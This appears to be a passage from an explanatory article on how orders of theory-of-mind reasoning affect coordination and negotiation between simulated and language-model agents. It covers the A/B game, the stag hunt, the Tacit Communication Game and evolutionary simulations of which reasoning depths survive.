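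Aligned pairs did far better on every task, but the set-up favoured a clear result. With random first choices, about half of the A/B games would have started with a success. According to the derivation, those pairs would have scored in every round regardless of their orders, and the failing pairs would have averaged about 37.5 points when they saw only the last choice. The researchers started from a failed round to remove this effect.

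The deeper agent's partner was also unusually easy to predict, because the agent simulated it using the same language model that the partner ran on. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulation and the partner would rarely differ. Where all 30 runs gave the same score, the repetition adds little evidence, because the model probably produced nearly the same answers each time.

### One order apart, or one odd and one even

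Mu and colleagues attribute the failures to insufficient or excessive reasoning about the partner. In the odd-even derivation, however, agents fail to coordinate because both react to the failed round in the same way. Two ToM-0 agents, for instance, do not reason excessively, yet they fail as badly as two ToM-2 agents.

With orders 0 to 2, the experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because the pairs that are one order apart (ToM-0 with ToM-1 and ToM-1 with ToM-2) are also the only pairs with one odd and one even order.

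A ToM-3 agent and a ToM-0 agent are misaligned by Mu and colleagues' definition because their orders differ by three. But after a failed round in the A/B game, the ToM-0 agent switches and the ToM-3 agent stays, so the derivation predicts that they would score 75 points. The ToM-3 agent would predict its partner's choice correctly despite being wrong about its partner's order. The experiments stopped at order two, so they did not test this prediction.

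Something like the odd-even rule also holds in games with more options, if both players always receive the same reward and every action has a single best response. We can build a chain from Ann's ToM-0 action, Ben's best response to it, Ann's best response to that, and so on. The shared reward never falls along this chain, because each player can always keep their previous action. If the number of actions is finite, the chain must therefore settle on an equilibrium, where the two actions are best responses to each other.

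Ann follows the chain that starts from her ToM-0 action when her order is even, and Ben follows it when his is odd. A second chain starts from Ben's ToM-0 action, and Ann follows it when her order is odd and Ben when his is even. The two chains may settle on different equilibria. At high enough orders, one odd and one even player always choose actions from the same equilibrium, while two odd or two even players may combine actions from different ones. In the A/B game, players who combine actions from different equilibria choose the same option.

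When both players reason at low orders, the gap between them can still matter. Ben at order three responds to what Ann would do at order two. If Ann is actually at order zero, he is sure to coordinate with her only if she would choose the same action at both orders. She does in the A/B game, but she may not in a game with more options. If her actions differ, ToM-0 might coordinate with ToM-1 and fail with ToM-3, as Mu and colleagues' account suggests. A test with a ToM-3 agent would be most informative if it included one game where the order-zero and order-two actions match and one where they differ.

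The argument fails when the players have opposed interests, because a best response can then lower the other player's reward. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* gives an example in which Ash flees north or south and his pursuers guess which way he went. South is more pleasant for everyone. If level 0 chooses at random, Ash goes south at level 1, north at levels 2 and 3, and south at levels 4 and 5. The pattern repeats every four levels, so whether a level is odd or even does not determine his choice.

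Choices can also cycle when players' interests only partly conflict. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) finds that strategies alternate from level to level in some versions of this game that let a player opt out.

The odd-even rule also depends on every player assuming that the other is exactly one order below. Suppose players instead use the cognitive hierarchy's mixture of lower orders, with an average of τ = 1.5. After a failed round, orders 0 to 3 behave as before, but a ToM-4 player puts the probability that its partner will switch at 50.7%, so it stays, like a ToM-3 player. The two would keep matching even though they are one order apart.

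Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno (2016), in *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games*, find similar complications in the snowdrift game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. A level-1 player cooperates on one side of a single payoff threshold and defects on the other. A level-2 player has three thresholds, two of which depend on how common the player thinks each lower level is. The pattern can become more complicated at each higher level.

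### Other differences between agents

If aligned orders work by making two similar agents act differently, other differences between the agents should work too. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In its test, two agents had ten steps to collect eight targets without communicating. In one version, a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and in another, only if both chose it in the same step.

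Some agents picked the action that looked most useful, which makes them roughly ToM-0. Others first predicted their partner's next choice and then responded to it, which makes them roughly ToM-1. All the agents ran on the same language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The table shows the share of games in which they collected every target.

| First agent | Second agent | Must choose different targets | Must choose the same target |
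|---|---|---|---|
| Does not predict | Does not predict | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Predicts | Predicts | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Predicts | Does not predict | 74.0% | 94.7% |
| Does not predict | Predicts | 97.3% | 88.7% |

The idea of aligned orders suggests that a mixed pair should do best when the agents have to choose different targets. This was true in one of the two seatings, but in the other the mixed pair did about as well as two predicting agents.

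Two predicting agents also did much better than two agents that made no predictions, whereas in the A/B game both kinds of pair fail completely. With several targets left, an agent can avoid its partner even when its prediction is wrong, because it only has to choose a different target. The predicting agents in this version were right about their partner's next target only about 30% of the time, and seeing the partner's past choices did not improve their accuracy.

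Yuan and colleagues also reversed the list of targets for one of the agents, a change unrelated to theory of mind. Two agents that made no predictions then succeeded in 94.7% of the games that required different choices, up from 40.7%. In the games that required the same choice, their success rate fell from 96.7% to zero. Each agent apparently favored targets near the top of its own list, so reversing one list led them to choose different targets even when they needed to choose the same one.

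Names can also work if both agents use them in the same way. Yuan and colleagues set the temperature to zero and gave two agents instructions for dividing up the targets by role. When the agents had identical descriptions, they succeeded in 0.7% of the games that required different choices. Naming them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%.

Without any such difference, agents need randomness to coordinate. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026), which calls the A/B game XOR, notes that identical agents without randomness provably miss the best payoff when they cannot communicate. If they can exchange one round of messages, each can send the other a random string of bits. The strings will probably differ, and a shared rule such as "the agent with the lower string takes A" then determines which action each agent takes.

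Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found the same difficulty in single-round games. They told each of thirteen language models that the other player was running the same model. On their scale, 1 is the best joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 is the worst joint outcome. Several smaller models scored above zero in games that reward matching choices but below −0.5 in games that reward different ones. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above zero in nearly all the two-player games, so copies of a model do not always have this difficulty.

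### A third option

Mu and colleagues also tried a version of the A/B game with a third option, C, and a temperature of 0.9 instead of 0.1. The agents still got 5 points each if their choices differed, so every choice by the partner now had two good responses. The table shows average points out of 75, with two figures for each pairing in which the agents also swapped seats.

| Pair | Agents see the last choice | Agents see counts |
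|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 with ToM-1 | 73.5 and 74.0 | 65.3 and 71.3 |
| ToM-1 with ToM-2 | 46.5 and 61.0 | 55.8 and 70.3 |
| ToM-0 with ToM-2 | 64.2 and 66.0 | 55.3 and 63.3 |
| ToM-0 with ToM-0 | 40.5 | 35.3 |
| ToM-1 with ToM-1 | 54.3 | 50.5 |
| ToM-2 with ToM-2 | 58.8 | 50.3 |

The advantage of aligned pairs fell from 75 points to about 7 when the agents saw only the last choice, and from about 63 points to 15 when they saw counts. Mu and colleagues conclude that alignment matters most when the best action is clear and the agents choose it reliably.

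Part of the change is due to chance. Yuan and colleagues prove that two agents who choose independently, with the same probabilities over K options, will choose different options at most 1 − 1/K of the time. The limit is 1/2 for two options and 2/3 for three. Players who choose each option with equal probability would therefore average 50 points in the new game, compared with 37.5 in the old one.

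ToM-1 with ToM-2 scored 46.5 in one seating, below that average and below four of the five misaligned results in the same column. The pair scored 61.0 with the seats swapped. The game is the same for both players, so some of this difference is probably noise. The paper reports a variance of 32.65 for the lower score, but the values it labels as variances fit standard deviations. If they are standard deviations, the lower score has a standard error of about 6 points. The two seatings still average about 54, well below the 65 points that ToM-0 and ToM-2 averaged.

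One possible reason is that a ToM-1 agent's choice is harder to predict when there are three options. Suppose both agents chose A in the last round, and the ToM-1 agent expects its partner to move to B. It can choose A or C, and either works if the partner is a ToM-0 agent that does move to B. A ToM-2 partner, however, has to guess which of the two the ToM-1 agent will choose. If it expects A and the ToM-1 agent chooses C, it may choose C as well. Mu and colleagues do not report the individual choices, and the scores alone are not enough to confirm this explanation.

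It is also unclear how much of the change came from the extra option and how much from the higher temperature. Two ToM-0 agents that both chose A can each move to B or C. If they always break this tie the same way, such as by taking the first letter, they will keep colliding and score nothing. If each breaks it at random, they will average about 49 points, compared with the 40.5 that the pair in the experiment scored. A higher temperature makes two copies of a model less likely to break a tie the same way, so the two changes probably reinforced each other. To separate their effects, researchers would have to run the two-option game at 0.9 and the three-option game at 0.1.

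### Agreeing on the worse outcome

Players can also predict each other perfectly and still get a poor result. In a stag hunt, Ann and Ben each choose between hunting a stag, which is risky because they can catch it only together, and hunting a hare, which is safe because either can catch one alone. The table shows Ann's payoff first.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
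| **Ann hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose a ToM-0 player assumes that the other player chooses at random, and cares only about its own payoff. At order zero, Ann expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 points from the stag and 3 from the hare, so she hunts hare. At order one, she expects Ben to hunt hare, so her best response is again the hare. The same is true at every higher order.

Ann and Ben get 3 points each, whatever their orders, when they could have had 4. Every player above order zero predicts the other's choice correctly, so aligning their orders would not help. Deeper reasoning would not help either, because each further step leads to the same choice as the base-level assumption.

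Camerer and colleagues found that further steps of reasoning leave the choice unchanged in the two-player stag hunt. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues prove that this holds for any mixture of lower levels that the players assume. If level 1 hunts hare, a level-2 player thinks that fewer than half of the others hunt stag, which makes the stag even less attractive. If level 1 hunts stag, the same reasoning makes the stag more attractive. In the snowdrift game, a choice becomes less attractive when more of the others make it, so players at deeper levels can choose differently.

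In such a game, the risk-dominant option is the one with the higher expected payoff against a partner who chooses each option half the time. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* gives an example in which each hunter's share of the stag is worth 5 and a hare is worth 3. Hunting hare is risk-dominant because hunting stag has an expected payoff of only 2.5 against such a partner. With a random base level, players at every order would therefore hunt hare, and each would get 2 points less than if they both hunted stag. They would hunt stag only if a share of it were worth more than 6.

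The result depends on the players' goals as well as their assumptions. If Ann and Ben cared about their total payoff in the first version, Ann would expect a total of ½ × 8 + ½ × 3 = 5.5 from hunting stag and ½ × 3 + ½ × 6 = 4.5 from hunting hare. She would hunt stag, and so would players of every higher order. Agents that share all their rewards, as in Mu and colleagues' experiments, would avoid the problem in this particular game.

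Language models often do well in stag hunts against copies of themselves. In experiments by Sinishaw and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in stag hunts and public goods games, although the researchers told them to maximise their own reward. A player whose reasoning starts from a partner who chooses by coin flip would score that high only if hunting the stag were also the better choice against such a partner. The models may have started by assuming a more cooperative partner, perhaps because they knew it was a copy.

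A different base level can also make the order matter again. Suppose an order-zero player expects the other to repeat its last choice, and in the last round Ann hunted stag while Ben hunted hare. If both are at order zero, Ann switches to hare and Ben switches to stag, so they fail to coordinate again. If both are at order one, they repeat their choices and also fail.

If Ann is at order one and Ben at order zero, she expects him to move to the stag and stays with it herself. They get 4 points each in that round and every later one. If Ann is at order zero and Ben at order one, she moves to the hare. He expects this and stays with the hare, and they get 3 points each from then on. Both pairs are one order apart and both coordinate, but they settle on different outcomes.

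## When the agents have different roles and information

In the A/B game, Ann and Ben have the same choices and see the same things. But in many joint tasks, one partner knows something the other needs, and then it matters which of them reasons more deeply. De Weerd and colleagues studied this with the Tacit Communication Game, which psychologists designed to find out how people communicate without a shared language.

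### The Tacit Communication Game

Ben is the Sender and Ann is the Receiver. Each has a token that starts on the middle tile of a small board.

| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Ann and Ben each have a token that has to end on its own goal tile, but only Ben knows where the goals are. He moves first, and his path must end on his own goal. Ann watches and then moves her token to the tile she thinks is her goal. They cannot talk, so his path is her only clue. Afterwards both find out whether they succeeded, but if they failed, Ann does not learn where she should have gone.

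De Weerd and colleagues write a path as a string of letters for up, down, left and right, with a dot for a pause. In their example, Ben's goal is tile 1 and Ann's is tile 3. Ben takes the path "rull" (right, up, left, left), which crosses tiles 6, 3 and 2 before it reaches tile 1.

Any path that ends on Ben's goal can stand for any tile if both players understand it the same way, so the game has many equilibria. People settle on one easily. De Weerd and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs succeeded in over 95% of trials when both tokens had the same shape. In *Recipient design in human communication* (2012), Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues found that Senders most often marked the Receiver's tile by pausing on it. The simulated agents start without this habit.

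### Opposite lessons from one failure

At order zero, Ben records how Ann responds to each path and expects the same response next time. For a path he has never used, he gives each of the nine tiles a probability of 1/9. Ann records which tile each path stands for.

Suppose Ben sends "rull", and Ann wrongly guesses tile 6. Ben now believes that "rull" makes Ann go to tile 6, while Ann believes that it means any tile except 6.

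Later, Ben's goal is again tile 1, and this time Ann's really is tile 6. Ben sends "rull", and Ann goes to a different tile. He then links the path to the tile she tried, which she has now ruled out. A path that has failed once therefore keeps failing as long as Ann has other tiles to try. Only a new path can succeed, and Ann has a one-in-nine chance of guessing the right tile from it. New paths therefore fail eight times on average for each pair of goals, in addition to the failures with old paths.

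If Ann is at order one, she works out when a ToM-0 Sender would have chosen the path she sees. After answering "rull" with tile 6, she expects Ben to believe that "rull" leads her there, so if he sends it again, she goes to tile 6. If Ben is at order zero, that is what he means. They now have a convention from a failed attempt, even though Ann never found out what "rull" meant the first time. She also reasons that Ben would not use a new path for a tile that already has a working one. Each new path therefore gives one more tile a working path, whether or not she guesses correctly.

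If Ben is at order one and Ann at order zero, he expects her to avoid tile 6 after the failure. He can keep sending "rull" for tile 3 while she tries the other tiles. Repeating it is better than switching to a new path, because she now has eight tiles to choose from instead of nine.

At order two, Ann expects Ben to reason this way, so she takes a second "rull" to mean some tile other than 6, as she would at order zero.

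### Falling back to a lower order

The agents do not have to act at their highest order. Each has a confidence weight cₖ between 0 and 1 for every order k above zero. Let bₖ(m, l) be the probability that order k alone gives to Ann going to tile l after path m. Ben's combined belief is

Bₖ(m, l) = cₖ · bₖ(m, l) + (1 − cₖ) · Bₖ₋₁(m, l), starting from B₀ = b₀.

After the failed "rull", Ben's zero-order prediction gives tile 6 a probability of 1. His first-order prediction gives each of the other eight tiles 1/8. With c₁ = 0.8, the combined belief is 0.2 for tile 6 and 0.1 for tile 3. A new path has a probability of 1/9 (about 0.11) for every tile. Ben will therefore use "rull" if he wants Ann to go to tile 6 and a new path if he wants her to go to tile 3, just as he would at order zero. He makes the opposite choices only if c₁ is above 8/9.

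Ben raises cₖ when Ann goes to a tile that his order-k prediction allowed, and lowers it when she does not. If the prediction allowed n tiles, the size of the change depends on f = (10 − n)/9. The new weight is (1 − f) · cₖ + f after a correct prediction and (1 − f) · cₖ after a wrong one, so predictions that allow fewer tiles change it more. Suppose c₁ is 1, Ben sends "rull" a second time, and Ann goes to tile 6 again. His first-order prediction allowed eight tiles but not tile 6, so f is 2/9 and c₁ falls to 7/9 (about 0.78), which is enough to make him treat "rull" as a ToM-0 Sender would.

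Ann's rule is cruder because she learns less from a failure. After a success, she sets cₖ to 1 if order k pointed to the right tile and to 0 otherwise. After a failure, she sets cₖ to 0 if order k pointed only to the tile she tried, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. These weights track how well each order has predicted so far, which is simpler than a Bayesian estimate of the partner's order.

### Which role gains from reasoning

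In the simulations, the two goals were always different tiles and neither was the middle tile, which leaves 56 combinations. Each pair played until it had succeeded at all of them. In the first version of the game, Senders chose the shortest path among those they thought equally likely to work. The table shows the average number of failed trials before a pair finished.

| | Receiver at ToM-0 | Receiver at ToM-1 | Receiver at ToM-2 |
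|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender at ToM-0** | 771.3 | 49.4 | 290.3 |
| **Sender at ToM-1** | 220.6 | 139.1 | 107.5 |
| **Sender at ToM-2** | 258.3 | 51.6 | 144.2 |

Two ToM-0 agents do worst by a wide margin, with almost 14 failures per combination. The best pair is a ToM-0 Sender with a ToM-1 Receiver, which fails less than once per combination. Raising the order of either agent in that pair makes the result worse.

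In every row and every column, the best partner is exactly one order away, as Mu and colleagues would expect from their games with identical roles. But which agent reasons more deeply also matters a great deal. A pair with one agent at order zero and the other at order one fails 49 times if the Receiver is the deeper agent and 221 times if the Sender is.

The Sender already knows both goals. First-order reasoning stops him from relying on paths that the Receiver has given up on, but she still has to find her tile by trial and error. If she crosses off one of nine tiles after each failure, she fails four times on average before finding the right one. Over 56 combinations, that makes 224 failures, very close to the simulated result. The Receiver's own reasoning, by contrast, gives her some of the information she lacks.

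Two ToM-1 agents, each mistaking the other for a ToM-0 agent, fail 139 times. The University of Groningen's *Tacit Communication Game*, a web page with a playable version of the model, recommends that one of the two use order zero. The simulations support this advice only for the Sender. Failures fall to 49 if the Sender drops to order zero but rise to 221 if the Receiver does, so a pair one order apart can do worse than a pair of equal order.

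The ToM-2 Receiver does badly with a ToM-0 Sender because she overestimates his theory of mind. After a failure, she does what a ToM-0 Receiver would do and avoids the tile he now expects her to choose. The pair still fails far less often than two ToM-0 agents, probably because her confidence weights let her fall back to first-order reasoning, which a ToM-0 Receiver cannot do.

### Why a shared preference makes order two useful

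In the first version of the game, second-order theory of mind did not improve the best result. De Weerd and colleagues then made the Senders more like people by having them prefer short paths through the Receiver's goal when several paths seemed equally likely to work.

| | Receiver at ToM-0 | Receiver at ToM-1 | Receiver at ToM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender at ToM-0** | 776.4 | 6.8 | 108.9 |
| **Sender at ToM-1** | 224.8 | 84.6 | 12.9 |
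| **Sender at ToM-2** | 249.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first column has hardly changed. The paths now contain a good clue, but a ToM-0 Receiver does not use it because she does not consider why the Sender chose those paths.

A ToM-1 Receiver can use it the first time she sees a path. Suppose Ann sees "rull", which visits tiles 6, 3, 2 and 1. Her goal cannot be tile 9, because the path does not go there. It is unlikely to be tile 2, because Ben could have sent the shorter path "ul". She has to guess between tiles 3 and 6.

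If Ben is at order two, he can go through this reasoning before he moves. He sees that "rull" has only a 50% chance of sending Ann to tile 3. The path "urll" is just as long and visits tiles 2, 3, 2 and 1. Ann will rule out tile 2 for the same reason as before, which leaves only tile 3. Ben therefore prefers "urll", which he would have no reason to do at order zero or one. At order two, he never fails with a ToM-1 Receiver.

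The ToM-2 Sender also never fails with a ToM-2 Receiver, although they reason at the same order. She thinks he is a ToM-1 Sender, who therefore expects her to respond to a new path at random. Such a Sender would default to short paths through her goal, as a ToM-0 Sender would, so she reads new paths as a ToM-1 Receiver does. Her reading would differ only after a failure, which never occurs in this pairing.

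Second-order reasoning helps only when the Sender's preference among paths depends on information the Receiver lacks. When Senders care only about length, the Receiver can infer almost nothing about her goal tile from a new path. A ToM-2 Sender can foresee that she will have to guess, but he has no path that would help her. When his preference does depend on private information, she can infer her goal tile from the path, and he can look for a path that she can interpret in only one way.

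The Receiver must know the preference too. She interprets a path by imagining which path she would have sent, and the simulation gives her the same preference as the Sender from the start. The perfect score therefore depends on a kind of prior agreement, which two strangers may not have. De Weerd and colleagues did not test pairs with different preferences. If Ann and Ben both knew that a pause marks her tile, they would never fail either, and they would not need to reason about each other's beliefs.

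In other games, the receiver needs the deeper reasoning. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a word game in which Alice gives hints to her teammate Bob while Eve tries to intercept them. Alice avoids hints that are too literal, because Eve would understand them. To guess as well as he can, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about Eve's beliefs, which is second-order reasoning.

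### Simulated Senders with human Receivers

In *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025) had 40 people play 30 trials with each simulated Sender. The ToM-0 Sender takes the shortest path through the Receiver's tile, so even the lowest order has the human-like preference for short paths. The ToM-1 Sender expects the Receiver to choose at random among the tiles on the path, so it visits as few different tiles as it can. The ToM-2 Sender expects the Receiver to rule out tiles that a shorter path would have covered, so it deliberately takes a detour to the Receiver's goal.

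People found the right tile 78% of the time with the ToM-2 Sender, significantly more often than with the other two. The ToM-1 Sender had no advantage over the ToM-0 Sender, and people took longer to respond to it (4.3 seconds, compared with 3.0). One likely reason is that the ToM-1 Sender models the Receiver as choosing at random among the tiles on a path, which people do not do.

A fourth Sender used no nested beliefs and instead marked the Receiver's tile with moves that break ordinary expectations about motion, such as suddenly turning back. People were right 67% of the time with this Sender, again significantly more often than with the ToM-0 and ToM-1 Senders. Buidze and colleagues conclude that it is about as effective as the ToM-2 Sender, but the evidence for this is weak, because the two differ by 11 percentage points and the Bayesian test slightly favoured a difference over equality.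 The result still shows that a Sender can do better than the ToM-1 Sender without reasoning any deeper.

The surprising Sender's paths also resembled human Senders' paths more than the ToM-2 Sender's did. But Blokpoel and colleagues studied how human Senders changed their paths after particular mistakes by the Receiver, and found that perspective taking explained the changes better than simple rules of thumb. The two findings are compatible if people begin with an obvious signal and think harder about their partner when it fails.

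### When interests partly conflict

In the Tacit Communication Game, Ann and Ben succeed or fail together. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, put similar agents into a negotiation where each tried to get a high score for itself. The agents played Colored Trails, a board game in which each player has four coloured chips and a private goal on a 5 by 5 board. To enter a tile, a player gives up a chip of the matching colour. A step towards the goal earns 100 points, reaching it earns another 500, and every unused chip is worth 50. The players take turns proposing trades until one accepts or withdraws, and both lose a point each round.

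A ToM-0 agent learns which kinds of offer its partners tend to accept. A ToM-1 agent also uses the partner's offers to work out where the partner wants to go. A ToM-2 agent considers what its own offers reveal about its goal, and can choose an offer that makes the goal clear or one that misleads the partner.

Two ToM-0 agents could do surprisingly well, gaining more than 400 points between them when both had a learning speed of about 0.2. But each could get a larger share by adapting more slowly than the other. If neither adapted at all, they repeated their offers and the negotiation failed.

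First-order reasoning helped prevent this breakdown, but the ToM-1 agent made the concessions and its ToM-0 partner took the larger share of the gains. When its learning speed was 0.4 or less, the ToM-1 agent withdrew before making a first offer to a ToM-0 partner, because it assumed that the partner adapted as slowly as it did and that bargaining would not be worthwhile.

A ToM-2 agent typically gained more than its ToM-1 partner, but with a ToM-0 partner it did no better than a ToM-1 agent would. Two ToM-2 agents divided the gains about equally. The learning speed that was best for each agent was also best for the pair, so neither had a reason to be stubborn. Their best joint score was lower than that of the best ToM-0 pair, partly because ToM-2 agents open with offers they expect the partner to refuse, which lengthens the negotiation. De Weerd and colleagues had predicted that joint scores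 would rise with either agent's order of theory of mind, but they found no evidence for this.

The order that matters most therefore differs between the two games. When the players share a reward, it does not matter which of them adapts, and a first-order Receiver brings most of the improvement. When each player has its own score, an agent that understands what its partner wants may end up giving way. The agent gains more once it can also influence what the partner believes about the agent's goal.

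De Weerd and colleagues also had 27 students negotiate with the agents, in eight games at each order. The students scored 60 points more than the ToM-0 agents, 50 points less than the ToM-1 agents, and about the same as the ToM-2 agents. Nobody told them that their partners reasoned at different orders, but their offers looked more like the product of second-order reasoning when the partner was at order two. A ToM-3 agent built on the same model assessed the offers, so this result shows that they resembled those of the model's ToM-2 agents, but the students may have reached them in some other way.

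### Familiar situations and predictable partners

In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), two agents compete to trade with a third, and all three can see every goal and chip. After the agents had practised 1,000 times on the same board with the same goals, a ToM-0 agent facing a ToM-0 competitor gained 14.8 points on average, and a ToM-1 agent gained 16.8. When every game had a new board, the ToM-0 agent gained nothing, because it had no past results for that board and kept asking for all the chips, while the ToM-1 agent gained 22.0 points. Orders two and three brought further gains when the competitor also used theory of mind, but order four brought none.

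De Weerd and colleagues suggest that higher orders tend to help less in cooperation than in competition because cooperative partners try to be predictable, which makes it easier for a ToM-0 agent to learn what they do. This seems to conflict with results from the Tacit Communication Game, where second-order reasoning became useful only after the Senders had become more predictable.

The two results concern different kinds of predictability. When the same situation recurs, a ToM-0 agent can rely on what happened last time, so deeper reasoning adds little. When the partner has a known preference, an agent that reasons about the partner can predict its actions in situations new to both. The ToM-2 Sender's perfect record depends on such predictions, because the Sender has to get all 56 combinations right the first time they come up.

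## Learning from repeated play and which depths survive

Agents that play together for hundreds of rounds can learn what kind of partner they have. In *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?*, Devaine and colleagues built agents of orders 0 to 4 that learn this way, had them all play one another, and used the scores to simulate which orders would survive natural selection.

### How the agents learn

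A ToM-0 agent tracks its partner's drifting tendency with two numbers. One is an estimate μ of the log-odds that the partner will choose option A, where μ = 0 means even chances, and the other is a variance Σ that measures how unsure the agent is. The probability that corresponds to μ is p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). After each round, the agent updates both numbers:

new Σ = 1 / (1/(Σ + σ) + p(1 − p))

new μ = μ + new Σ · (a − p)

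Here a is 1 if the partner chose A and 0 otherwise, and σ is the amount of drift the agent assumes. A choice changes the estimate more when it is surprising or when the agent is unsure. To predict the next move, the agent shifts p slightly towards one half to allow for its uncertainty.

A ToM-1 agent assumes that its partner learns by this rule, and estimates the partner's σ and the randomness of its choices.

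From order two upwards, an agent must also infer which lower order its partner uses. A ToM-2 agent runs one model of a ToM-0 partner and one of a ToM-1 partner. If it initially considers both equally likely, and the partner then makes a choice to which the ToM-0 model gave a probability of 80% and the ToM-1 model 30%, the probability that the partner is at order zero rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. A ToM-4 agent has to weigh four such models, each with its own unknown drift and randomness.

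These agents therefore drop the basic definition's assumption that the partner is exactly one order below them. At every order, they choose the option with the higher expected payoff, with a little randomness.

### One game with a shared interest and one without

The competitive game was hide and seek. The hider wins a point from the seeker if their choices differ, and the seeker wins a point from the hider if they match.

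The cooperative game was the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to choose the same option, but Ann prefers A and Ben prefers B. The table lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses A** | 2, ½ | −1, −1 |
| **Ann chooses B** | −1, −1 | ½, 2 |

This game resembles the A/B game. Each player either insists on their own favourite or gives in to the other's, and they coordinate only when one insists and the other gives in. Unlike in the A/B game, the player who insists then gets four times as much as the one who gives in.

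If the partner is equally likely to insist or give in, a player gains 0.5 points on average by insisting and loses 0.25 by giving in. A player should give in only if the partner's chance of giving in is below one third.

Suppose Ann and Ben are both at order zero, start with μ = 0 and Σ = 1, assume no drift and always take the better option. Both insist for the first three rounds, and each one's estimate of the probability that the other will give in falls from 50% to 41%, 35% and then 31%. This is below one third, so both give in in round four and again fail to coordinate. Seeing the other give in raises each estimate to 39%, so both insist in round five.

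### Results of the 25 pairings

Devaine and colleagues ran every pairing of orders 0 to 4 for 512 rounds, repeated this 500 times, and compared the average total scores.

| Pair | Battle of the sexes | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Both ToM-0 or both ToM-1 | Fail to coordinate | Neither gains |
| Different orders | Coordinate well | The deeper agent wins |
| Both ToM-2, both ToM-3 or both ToM-4 | Coordinate well | Neither gains |

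Randomness in the agents' choices could in principle separate two ToM-0 or two ToM-1 agents, but these pairs still failed in the battle of the sexes. They predicted each other correctly only half the time.

Orders above two brought no further benefit in that game. ToM-1 agents with deeper partners achieved the best results. A ToM-0 agent also coordinated well with a ToM-2 agent, although this pairing failed almost completely in the experiments of Mu and colleagues. The ToM-2 agents in those experiments always assumed a ToM-1 partner, whereas a learning ToM-2 agent can discover that its partner is ToM-0 and respond as a ToM-1 agent would.

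In hide and seek, a ToM-1 agent predicted a ToM-0 opponent very well, while the ToM-0 agent was almost always wrong about the ToM-1 agent's next move. In the battle of the sexes, both agents predicted each other correctly. The less sophisticated player is at a disadvantage only when the other player has a reason to be unpredictable.

Even in hide and seek, an agent won by a smaller margin the more levels it was above its opponent. A ToM-4 agent beat a ToM-0 agent, but by less than a ToM-1 agent did. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost. An agent that considers more possible kinds of opponent has more to learn from the same moves, so its predictions are less accurate.

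### How two ToM-2 agents coordinate

A ToM-2 agent assumes its partner is at order zero or one, so two ToM-2 agents always misjudge each other's order. In the battle of the sexes, one comes to believe that its partner is at order zero, and the other that its partner is at order one.

Suppose Ann takes Ben for a ToM-0 agent and Ben takes Ann for a ToM-1 agent. Ann then acts as a ToM-1 agent and Ben as a ToM-2 agent, so they coordinate like a pair with different orders. Ben underestimates what Ann is capable of, but he is right about how she is reasoning. Ann is wrong about both Ben's ability and his reasoning, which does no harm as long as Ben responds correctly to what she does.

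The split probably starts with randomness in their choices. If Ann happens to insist in a round when Ben gives in, Ann sees Ben give in and Ben sees Ann insist, so they can draw different conclusions. Each then acts on those conclusions, which gives the other more evidence of the same kind.

Two ToM-3 agents or two ToM-4 agents also almost never settled on the same belief about each other. But in hide and seek, two agents of the same order almost always each believed the other was exactly one order lower. So their beliefs were the same, and their predictions were unrelated to what the opponent tended to do.

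A ToM-0 or ToM-1 agent cannot separate in this way from a partner of the same order. A ToM-0 agent has no belief about its partner's order, and a ToM-1 agent considers only one possible order. So in this game, the benefit of order two comes from being able to consider more than one possible order for the partner.

### Which orders survive

Devaine and colleagues simulated evolution with replicator dynamics, in which a type's share of the population grows when it scores above average and shrinks when it scores below. They started from 128 mixtures of the five orders, and within each game every mixture led to the same result.

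In hide and seek, the orders died out from lowest to highest until only ToM-4 was left. In the battle of the sexes, ToM-0 disappeared quickly and ToM-1 settled at one third of the population. ToM-2 then slowly displaced ToM-3 and ToM-4 and approached two thirds. The researchers conclude that cooperation favours lower levels of sophistication, and that limited depth can be explained without biological drawbacks such as the need for a larger brain.

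A simple calculation gives the same shares and suggests where they come from. Suppose a ToM-1 agent always gets its favourite with a ToM-2 partner, two ToM-2 agents always match and each gets its favourite half the time, and two ToM-1 agents always miss. The average payoff per round is then:

| | Partner at ToM-1 | Partner at ToM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| **ToM-1 agent** | −1 | 2 |
| **ToM-2 agent** | ½ | 1¼ |

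If ToM-1 agents make up a share x of the population, they average −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x points. ToM-2 agents average ½x + 1¼(1 − x) = 1.25 − 0.75x. These averages are equal when x = 1/3. ToM-1 agents score more and spread when their share is below 1/3, but decline when it is higher because they meet each other too often.

On this account, ToM-1 agents survive because they get the better outcome. A ToM-1 agent expects a ToM-0 partner to adapt, so it insists on its preferred outcome, and a ToM-2 partner anticipates this and gives in. Agents average 1 point in the stable mixture, less than the 1.25 points they would average if all were ToM-2.

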